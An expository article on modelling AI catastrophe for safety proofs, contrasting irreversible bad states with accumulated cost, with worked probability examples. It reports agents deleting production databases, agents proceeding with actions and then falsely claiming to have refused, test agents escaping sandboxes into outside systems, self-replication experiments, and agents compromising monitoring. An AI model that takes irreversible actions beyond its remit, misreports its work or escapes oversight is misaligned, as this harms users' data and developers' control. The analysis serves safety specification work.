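# Modeling AI catastrophe as an irreversible bad state or as accumulating damage

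## Two ways to write down a catastrophe

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, editing files, sending emails or spending money. A safety proof is a mathematical argument that an agent will not cause a catastrophe, or that the probability that it will is below a stated figure. Anyone writing such a proof must first define catastrophe mathematically. One common way is to name a bad state of the world and limit the probability that the agent ever brings it about. The other is to assign a number to each bit of damage and limit the total. Both come from older work on robots, controllers and planning under uncertainty, and researchers now apply them to language-model agents. It is often harder than it looks to tell which one suits a given harm.

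### Why a proof needs a specification

Developers check today's AI systems mostly by having people try to make them misbehave, then fixing the problems found or holding back the release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that such tests can miss serious failures and so give no rigorous guarantee. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the agent affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the agent meets the specification within the world model.

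The verifier takes the specification as given, so the proof does not cover any harm that the specification's author left out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of language-model agents, states that "Formal verification is only as sound as its specification". Its evidence concerns translation from plain English into a formal planning language. On one benchmark, language models produced well-formed output 96.1% of the time, but GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning in only 24.8% of cases, and those of the best specially trained model in 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. A verifier accepts a well-formed but wrong specification just as it accepts a correct one, and then reports that it has found no violation.

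### The agent as a Markov decision process

The usual world model for an agent that acts in steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for chance:

P(s′ | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s

A state has to include everything that affects what happens next, which can be more than one would expect. Wang and Wei (2025) describe *ProbGuard*, a system for monitoring agents as they work, and give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. For that rule, the state must include the robot's location, whether the stove is on, and how long the robot has been away while it was on.

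The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions:

π(a | s) = the probability that the agent takes action a in state s

For a language-model agent nobody writes this rule down; it is whatever the model in fact does. Let the agent act for n steps and the result is a run, one complete sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ. The number of steps n is the horizon. Once the policy is fixed, every run has a probability, which one finds by multiplying along the sequence, as Cano Córdoba (2025) does in *Towards Responsible AI*:

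Pr(run) = π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Both ways of writing down a catastrophe are statements about these runs and how likely they are.

### Naming a bad state

Call B the set of bad states, the ones that the agent must not reach. The reachability probability is the probability that a run enters B at any step up to the horizon, and a reachability specification requires it to stay below a bound δ:

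Pr(sₜ ∈ B for some t ≤ n) ≤ δ

A run that enters B at step 3 has failed even if it leaves at step 4. Wang and Wei rely on experts in the agent's field of work to define B.

Some bad states are also absorbing, which means that the agent, once in such a state b, never leaves it:

P(b | b, a) = 1 for every action a

Calling a state absorbing means that no later action can undo it, which is a stronger claim than calling it bad. It can be hard to tell whether a real state is absorbing. Assuming a state b is absorbing also makes the arithmetic easier, because if runs never leave b, the chance of having reached b by step n equals the chance of being in b at step n.

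Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, use an absorbing state, one that can't be left once entered, to predict when language-model agents will break a safety rule. They sorted the agent's situation at each step into five risk levels, from SAFE to VIOLATED, and made VIOLATED absorbing because nobody can unsend an email. From 285 recorded runs, they estimated the probability of moving from each level to every other in one step. Raising the matrix of these probabilities to the power h gives the chance of a violation within h steps. An agent at MILD, the second-lowest level, had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps.

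In the same model, the chance of a violation over an unlimited horizon is 100% from every level. That number is weak evidence about real agents.

This result follows from the model's assumptions that every level leaves some chance of climbing higher and that no task ever ends. The recorded runs lasted about eight steps on average, and in system administration only 4% of them ended in a violation. The result still shows why a reachability specification needs a horizon, because without one it may be impossible for any agent to meet.

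Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, call an objective "reachability" when the decision maker wants to reach a state and "safety" when the decision maker wants to avoid it. These terms can mislead, because both objectives concern the probability of reaching the state, which the decision maker wants to raise in the first case and lower in the second. They also note that the best policy for one finite horizon can differ a good deal from the best policy for another.

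### Adding up the damage

The other approach puts a cost c(s, a), zero or more, on each action in each state. The accumulated cost of a run is the sum:

C = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Since C varies from run to run, a limit on it needs one more decision. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list a cap on the expected cost, E[C] ≤ d, among the most popular choices in research on training agents safely. An average can hide a few terrible runs among many good ones, however, so one may prefer to limit the tail probability, which is the probability that the accumulated cost exceeds a limit L:

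Pr(C > L) ≤ δ

Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, address the same question by studying the probability that a project stays within its budget rather than exceeds it. They use the example of a commuter who must not be late to show why minimising the average may be wrong. Walking may be the better choice even though the bus is faster on average.

### A coding agent with 1,000 tasks

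Suppose a company gives a coding agent 1,000 tasks. On each task, the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying data that nobody can restore and a 10% chance of wasting $10, say by rerunning tests for no reason. Assume that the tasks are independent.

Start with the data. The agent gets through one task without destroying any with probability 0.9999, and through all of them with probability 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. So

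Pr(unrecoverable loss) = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the company will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over the 1,000 tasks, this agent fails the specification. To pass, it would need a chance per task of no more than about 1 in 100,000.

The same arithmetic applies to errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps of the model, it does so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and n at 1,000, that lower bound is about 90.5%.

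Now the waste. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.1 × $10 = $1,000, and that figure alone gives no idea how far a bad run might go. To pass a limit of $1,200 the agent must waste money on at least 121 tasks. The number of wasteful tasks follows a binomial distribution, the one for counting heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin, and so

Pr(waste > $1,200) = Pr(Binomial(1000, 0.1) ≥ 121) ≈ 1.7%

Changing the horizon pulls the two harms in opposite directions.

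| Tasks | Chance of unrecoverable loss | Expected waste | Chance that waste is more than 20% above the expected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | $100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | $1,000 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 63% | $10,000 | less than 1 in a billion |

Over many tasks, higher and lower amounts of waste cancel out, so the total becomes more predictable as a share of the budget. Tasks that go well can't offset a destroyed database in the same way. However, the reassuring figures in the last column depend heavily on the waste from each task being independent. If one deployment in ten had a fault that wasted $10 on every task, and the other nine wasted nothing, the expected waste over 1,000 tasks would still be $1,000, but the chance of exceeding $1,200 would be 10%.

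The numbers in the example are invented, but coding agents have caused this kind of harm. In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the backups were lost because of how the hosting company's interface worked, so a world model of only the agent and the database would have missed the loss of the backups. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 reports of agents harming files or leaking their contents. Of the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% were unrecoverable.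 These reports don't give a rate of accidents per task, because nobody counted the tasks that went well, so they neither support nor undermine the figure of 1 in 10,000.

Waste is easier to measure because it happens so often. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) looks at three wasteful behaviors: fetching code the agent has already fetched, rewriting nearly identical scripts, and rerunning tests when nothing has changed. One or more of these occurred in at least 79% of each agent's tasks, and together they accounted for up to 22.75% of a task's cost. Real waste is therefore more frequent than in the example.

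### A yes-or-no fact and an amount

Unrecoverable loss either happens during a run or doesn't, whereas waste is an amount. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train walking robots and drones, show the difference by fitting both into one template. They assign a number to every run and limit its average. For an accumulated cost, the number is the sum of the costs. For a bad state, it is 1 if the run ever leaves the safe states and 0 otherwise, so the average is the probability of leaving them.

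The two requirements are not equivalent, although one can sometimes stand in for the other. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. In the example, an agent that carried on working after each accident would destroy data on 0.1 tasks on average, so the probability of any loss is at most 10%, just above the true 9.5%. But a low probability of ever entering an unsafe state doesn't guarantee a low expected number of visits, because the few runs that enter one may make a great many visits. One can also turn a limit on waste into a bad state by having the state record the running total.

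The $1,200 limit is arbitrary, though, since a company that has lost $1,210 is in much the same position as one that has lost $1,190. But when the last copy of a database disappears, the harm happens at that point. It is therefore useful to ask whether any proposed catastrophe has a state at which the harm happens, and four harms from AI agents are good test cases for this question.

Irreversible actions, such as deletion, seem to be the easy case, provided one can say which losses nobody could repair. In self-exfiltration, an AI system copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a place its developer does not control. The harm might occur when the copy is complete, or only when someone starts running it. In resource drain, the agent gradually uses up money or computing power, and it is unclear whether any state short of an empty account counts as a catastrophe.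 Erosion of oversight is a gradual fall in how often, or how well, people check what the agent does. Reviewers who once read every change may come to read one in twenty, and it is hard to say whether they lost control at any particular state along the way.

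## Absorbing states and irreversible actions

Deleting the only copy of a database seems to put the world into an absorbing state, a term that people who write specifications use in two senses. A state is naturally absorbing if, as a matter of fact, nothing anyone does can get the world out of it. It is absorbing by stipulation if the analyst stops following a run once it gets there, whatever would have happened next.

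### Natural and stipulated absorbing states

In model checking, the automatic calculation of probabilities for an MDP, states are routinely stipulated to be absorbing. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) describes the usual procedure. Before calculating the probability of reaching a set of states, the program replaces every transition out of those states with a loop back to the same state. This doesn't change the probability, because the original and altered models behave identically until the first visit to the set, and nothing that happens afterward affects whether the set was reached.

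Suppose an agent manages a server. Each hour, the server has a 1% chance of crashing if it is up and a 50% chance of restarting if it is down. At hour 100, the chance that it is down is about 2%. But under a specification that counts any crash during those 100 hours as failure, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model checker computes this figure by treating "down" as absorbing, even though the server usually restarts within a couple of hours.

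A reachability specification therefore needs only the stipulation that a state is absorbing. The calculation is the same whether that state represents a server crash, a spelling mistake or a nuclear war. Natural absorption is what justifies calling the harm a catastrophe. A company can make up for an hour of downtime, so it may be more sensible to penalize each crash than to forbid them all, but nobody can make up for a state that never ends. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) similarly defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and crashed robotic vehicles as well as larger disasters.

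Natural absorption is harder to establish than the formula P(b | b, a) = 1 suggests. After a database disappears, the world doesn't stand still. The company takes new bookings and buys new servers, and only the absence of the old records is permanent. The model needs a closed set B, a set of states that runs can enter but not leave:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ ∈ B | sₜ = b, a) = 1 for every b in B and every action a

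The actions here are the agent's own, so if a hosting company might restore the records, the transition probabilities must include that possibility. A modeller who leaves it out will wrongly conclude that the loss is permanent.

### The survival product

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, an agent faces a series of rounds. In round t it sees a situation and chooses an action, and μₜ is the probability that this action avoids catastrophe, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product:

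Pr(no catastrophe in T rounds) = μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

The rounds need not be independent, because each μₜ already assumes survival up to that point. One minus the product is the reachability probability.

The hazard in round t is 1 − μₜ. If it is a constant h, the chance of surviving T rounds is (1 − h)ᵀ, which goes to zero as T grows for any h above zero. In the coding-agent example, h is 1 in 10,000, so the agent is more likely than not to have caused a catastrophe by round 6,932, and its chance of getting through 100,000 rounds without one is about 0.005%. The same arithmetic applies to the SafetyDrift model, in which every run ends in a violation.

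An agent has a chance of surviving forever only if its hazard falls fast enough that the sum over all rounds is finite. If the hazard is 1% divided by the square of the round number, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. If it is 1% divided by the round number, the sum is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero, though the agent still has an 87% chance of surviving the first million rounds.

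A developer with a fixed horizon can accept a constant hazard if it is small enough. An agent meant to run indefinitely has to become safer as it works, so it has to learn. In most learning theory, the goal is for the average number of mistakes per round to approach zero, which is too weak for this purpose. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds does very well by that standard, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues instead require the extra risk, summed over all rounds, to approach zero.

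### Asking a mentor

An agent can't safely rely on trial and error when an error may be irreversible, so Plaut and colleagues give it a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. In any round the agent may ask the mentor for help, and the mentor shows what they would do. The agent never observes μₜ, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent succeeds if, as T grows, its chance of survival approaches the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero.

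In general, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds can't guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe. Whatever method it uses, there are environments in which the mentor is certain to survive but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof builds such an environment by cutting a line from 0 to 1 into equal sections, where each point on the line is a situation. Each section has one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and knowing which is which in one section gives no clue about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. A wrong guess has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal, even at the highest level of danger the construction allows. But the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance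 of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

This is a worst-case result. Without assuming something about the environment, nobody can rule out that an agent that seldom asks will almost surely cause a catastrophe. The result doesn't show that a particular agent in a particular office will do so.

One useful assumption is what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor would take action m(x′) in situation x′, then that action must be nearly as good as the mentor's own choice in any similar situation x:

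|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. The puzzle environment already satisfies this condition, so the condition alone isn't enough. The mentor's behavior must also come from a limited repertoire of policies. One measure of a repertoire is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which it contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each. In the puzzles this number grows without limit. The agent can succeed if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too heavily in a few places. If a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite, the agent can succeed even when an adversary chooses the situations. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm in familiar situations, and asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from any in which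 the mentor has already shown the proposed action.

That guarantee covers only survival, and an agent might survive without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that also have to earn reward, in MDPs where some states have no way out and nobody resets the agent. In the paper's example, one action leads to Heaven, with high reward forever, and the other leads to Hell, with low reward forever. Some earlier guarantees compare an agent only with what was still possible from the state it had reached, so an agent stuck in Hell counts as a success. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's whole run with the mentor's from the same start. Under much the same assumptions as before, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks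 for help still falls to zero.

The same paper also bounds the sum of the agent's hazards minus the sum of the mentor's, which it describes as the total irreversible damage. One algorithm can therefore have a guarantee about either a single catastrophe or accumulated damage.

Plaut and colleagues don't consider the method ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and it requires many questions. The bound on the number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of rounds and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With n = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. Describing what an agent faces on a company's servers surely takes more than ten numbers.

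### Whether agents stop before acting

A mentor helps only if the agent asks before it acts. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. Each pair consists of a sound task and a copy with one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the flawed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25% on average.

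The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks but 59.1% of the flawed ones. They were no more careful with flawed tasks that involved changing something, such as deleting a file, than with those that only asked for information. In 2.6% of runs on flawed tasks, the agent went ahead and then claimed to have refused. Seven models left a traveller without a flight by cancelling the booking before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

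The test dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better. Its scores also can't be converted into a hazard rate, because Liu and colleagues made the flawed tasks on purpose and nobody knows how often such situations come up in real work. Still, these agents often fail to do the one thing the mentor guarantee depends on.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes to handle users who change their minds halfway through a task. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, leaves the world as it was. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and can delete it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can make the outcome acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action,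 such as deleting unique data without a backup, has no compensation, or none at a tolerable cost.

If the user's new wishes conflict with a compensable action the agent has taken, the agent must use resources to compensate for it, however well it plans. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy them. Both statements follow from the definitions, so the hard part is classifying actions.

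In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi attempted this for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software. They used five classes, one more than Zhai and colleagues.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | 333 | Idempotent |
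| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | 31 | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | 18 | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | None |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | 115 | Irreversible |

Exact restoration (R1) has three requirements. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party on whose authority the agent acts must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. Finally, no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

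The rule about outsiders leads to a disagreement over email. Zhai and colleagues treat sending an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, since deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. SafetyDrift made a violation absorbing for much the same reason. Whether an email is compensable depends on its content, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a medical record.

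By these labels, 21.5% of all the tools are irreversible, as are more than half of the tools that change anything. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. This produced 148 ratings, of which 75 (50.7%) matched the registry. That figure isn't an accuracy rate, because nobody knows the right answers, or a measure of independent agreement, because the only reviewer was a co-author who saw the AI's suggestions.

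However, Sufi rated 67 of the mismatched tools higher than the registry did and only six lower, so on a stricter reading the irreversible share could be well above 21.5%. Some of the mismatches came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could repair it, which nobody can determine from the tool alone.

The experiments in the same paper support this. The registry classifies a tool for writing to a database as R4 because a change can't be rolled back once the tool has committed it. But Waghmare and Sufi could restore the old values when they had saved them first. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Restoring a whole file exactly to its earlier contents erased whatever a colleague had added since. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often recovery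 works in general.

Waghmare and Sufi also built a gate that prompts a person before any action in R2, R3 or R4. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks and found that it would have prompted someone 1,904 times, more than once for every five calls the agent made. The gate follows fixed rules, so this rate doesn't fall with experience the way Plaut and colleagues want.

### Three deletions

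In April 2026 an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, but the company had its data back two days later, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The loss had looked permanent at first. The agent had also wiped the backups on the same storage volume, according to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In an explanation quoted in Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026), the agent described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Railway, the hosting company, had kept separate "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

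The state was therefore not absorbing, although the outage lasted 30 hours. But PocketOS needed Railway's help to leave it, because the disaster backups belonged to Railway. That makes the deletion R3 rather than R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme.

Earlier that month, in the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked whether any snapshot of a deleted volume survived. An employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made on the website. The employee may not have known about the disaster backups, or the backups may not have included that volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad was first told that Railway could do nothing for customers without their own backups, then cited the PocketOS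 recovery and asked for the same help. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, so the command that the PocketOS agent used can now be undone within that time.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post about a case from July in which some data seems to have been lost permanently. Claude Opus 5 had direct access to the live database of a personal website. It ran a database tool called Prisma and gave it the live database as the "shadow" copy, which Prisma always empties before rebuilding. This reset all 22 tables, including the users, the reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Backups and other sources restored most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild the site. The same command would have done no harm with a real shadow copy.

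The third case looks worse, though the evidence for it is thinner. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased months of work on a finished season, and the show can't air. If the raw footage survives, editors can cut the season again, but that would take a lot of work and would compensate for the loss rather than restore the original edit.

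Early reports can therefore mislead anyone who counts such incidents. A first-day report on PocketOS would have counted among the 40% of cases classed as unrecoverable in the review of 207 reports of harm to files.

### Irreversibility belongs to the deployment

A specification that forbids certain commands will block some harmless actions and allow some permanent losses. To avoid both errors, the MDP state has to record whether a full copy of the data exists, who has the authority to restore it, and who has already seen the result. These are facts about the deployment, meaning the agent and the systems and people around it.

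Whether a deletion can be reversed also depends on time. With Railway's 48-hour delay, a deletion first leads to a state such as "deleted, 48 hours left". The world then returns to "intact" if somebody notices in time, or moves to "gone" if nobody does. Only "gone" belongs in the set of bad states. Ordinary backups also expire. According to its *Backups* page, Railway keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent deletes a few records and nobody notices for three months, the loss can become permanent without further action by the agent.

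The coding agent with 1,000 tasks failed its specification because its chance of destroying data was 9.5%, above the 1% limit. If the company adds a 48-hour delay and its staff catch 95% of deletions in time, the chance of permanent loss falls to 1 in 200,000 per task, or about 0.5% over all 1,000, and the same agent meets the specification. This assumes that the agent can't also remove the delay or the backups.

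Delays and backups don't help once an outsider has the data. Waghmare and Sufi let a deployment lower a tool's class if it reliably saves the earlier state first, but never when the action discloses something. A company can restore a customer list that an agent deleted, but it can't take back one that the agent published. The same problem arises with model weights copied outside the developer's control.

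## Self-exfiltration as a bad state

A model goes through several events before it ends up running on a stranger's computer, so whoever specifies self-exfiltration as a bad state has to decide which of those events is the catastrophe. This makes self-exfiltration a less clear case than it looks, even though a copy of the weights either is outside the developer's control or isn't.

### Four candidate states

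| State | What it means | Who can observe it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access | The agent acts on computers beyond its test environment | The developer, from network records | The developer can cut the connection but can't undo what the agent has already done |
| Outside copy | A complete copy of the weights is on a machine the developer doesn't control | The developer can see data leave, but not where it goes next | Anyone who finds and deletes every copy |
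| Running copy | The outside copy is answering requests | The owner of the hardware | The owner can switch it off, which leaves the weights in place |
| Lost copy | Nobody can find and delete all the copies | Nobody, since a failed search doesn't show whether a copy exists | Nobody |

An agent can break out of its test environment while its weights stay where they are. Developers often have an agent work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the actions the model chooses. The weights can be on a different machine.

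The states don't have to occur in the table's order. An agent with permission to read its weights and use the internet could upload them without breaking out of anything, and a copy can be lost without ever running. But an outside copy has to exist before there can be a running copy or a lost copy.

Of the four, only a lost copy is permanent by definition. It is also awkward to represent as a state in an MDP, because a state should describe only the present, and whether a copy is lost depends on whether anyone will ever find it.

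### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, some of its agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to an OpenAI technical report, the agents reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's own research network.

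All of this is outside access. In its account of the intrusions, OpenAI neither reports nor rules out that the agents copied any model weights. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organization that evaluates AI models, doesn't settle this, because the extent of the compromise was outside its scope. It does give a reason to doubt that the agents were after weights, since they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and copying themselves wouldn't have helped with that.

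Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. In six of the runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations, using internet access that a configuration mistake had left open. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs, and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

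In its September assessment, Anthropic also retracted some of its earlier claims. It had concluded from the models' written reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation, and it now considers that reasoning biased. Whether an agent tried to escape depends on judgments of this kind. It is better to specify the bad state by whether the agent's weights left, because that depends only on where the files went.

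It can be unclear whether an agent has left its test environment. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents never literally left the environment. A verifier that counted only escapes could have passed all 122 runs.

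Developers can in principle detect outside access, but they were slow to do so. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, twelve days after they reached the internet and four days after Hugging Face made the breach public. One of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company didn't yet understand what this implied for containment. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

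Finding every copy of a model can also be hard, even on the developer's own computers, and it would be much harder on other people's. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible. They then found another checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) still in use, and shut it down on July 29.

### From outside access to a running copy

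The incidents don't show whether an agent that gets into an outside system could set up a copy of a model there. RepliBench, a set of tests from April 2025, measured the necessary skills one at a time. *SOCK* (2025) tested replication from end to end and counted a success only if the copy was separate, running and worked as well as the original. Across eight models, 26 of 40 combinations of model and task (65%) succeeded. But copies on the same machine also counted, so this rate is weak evidence about the chance of escape.

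Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a second machine and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Four Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves with the following results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent took full control of the target | Runs that ended with a running copy |
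|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% |

The choice of bad state therefore strongly affects the failure rate. For the largest of these models, a specification that forbids taking over another machine would fail more than three times as often as one that forbids a running copy.

The gap may not last. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, produced a running copy in 6% of runs, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 33% for GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, the rate drops to about 73% for Opus 4.6 and about 15% for GPT-5.4.

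Air and colleagues also showed that a copy can make further copies. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy setting up the next.

These results show what the models can do when told to, against easy targets that each had one weakness and no defences. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them Qwen's to copy. A developer's security is supposed to protect such weights. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can get from outside access to a running copy, but not whether a closed model could steal its own weights.

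For a model with public weights, an outside copy exists before the agent does anything. Some agents in the experiment downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine. A specification of the bad state for such a model would have to refer to running copies that the agent sets up without permission.

Air and colleagues point out that once copies spread, a developer has to disable all of them. The number of copies therefore matters, as well as whether any exist. If investigators have a 95% chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others, a single copy survives 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 copies survives is 64%. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) accounts for this by weighting a model's rate of successful replication by measures of uncontrolled scaling, so a model gets a high risk score only if it both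 replicates and does so excessively.

### Why a verifier should name the outside copy

Of the four states, the outside copy is the best one to name. Since a running copy requires an outside copy first,

Pr(running copy by step n) ≤ Pr(outside copy by step n)

If a verifier proves that the chance of a copy existing outside the developer's systems is below 1 in a million, the chances of a running copy and of a lost copy are also below 1 in a million, because both are kinds of outside copy. This proof needs a world model of only the developer's own systems. A proof about running or lost copies would have to describe strangers' computers and how well investigators search them.

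Forbidding outside access would be stricter, but many useful agents need the internet to do their work, and a complete block is hard to guarantee. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that its strongest models found new paths to the internet when OpenAI set them to attack its strengthened containment. Outside access makes more sense as a warning sign that should trigger an investigation.

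A run should count as a failure as soon as a copy of the AI exists outside the developer's control, even though someone might delete the only such copy within the hour. The developer could rarely prove that there were no others, so it is safer to define this state as absorbing.

This specification could miss one important case. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company and compromises the systems meant to detect it. The agents can do this without their weights leaving the company. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, personally forecast in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be capable of this within six months.

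The definition can cover this case if "outside" refers to control, not location. A copy would then count as outside if it is on any machine the developer can't inspect and wipe, even one in the developer's own data center. By this standard, the cluster that agents took over on July 19 was still inside, because OpenAI could rebuild it. But if agents have compromised a developer's monitoring, the developer may wrongly believe it can still inspect everything.

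### Copying as an accumulation of data

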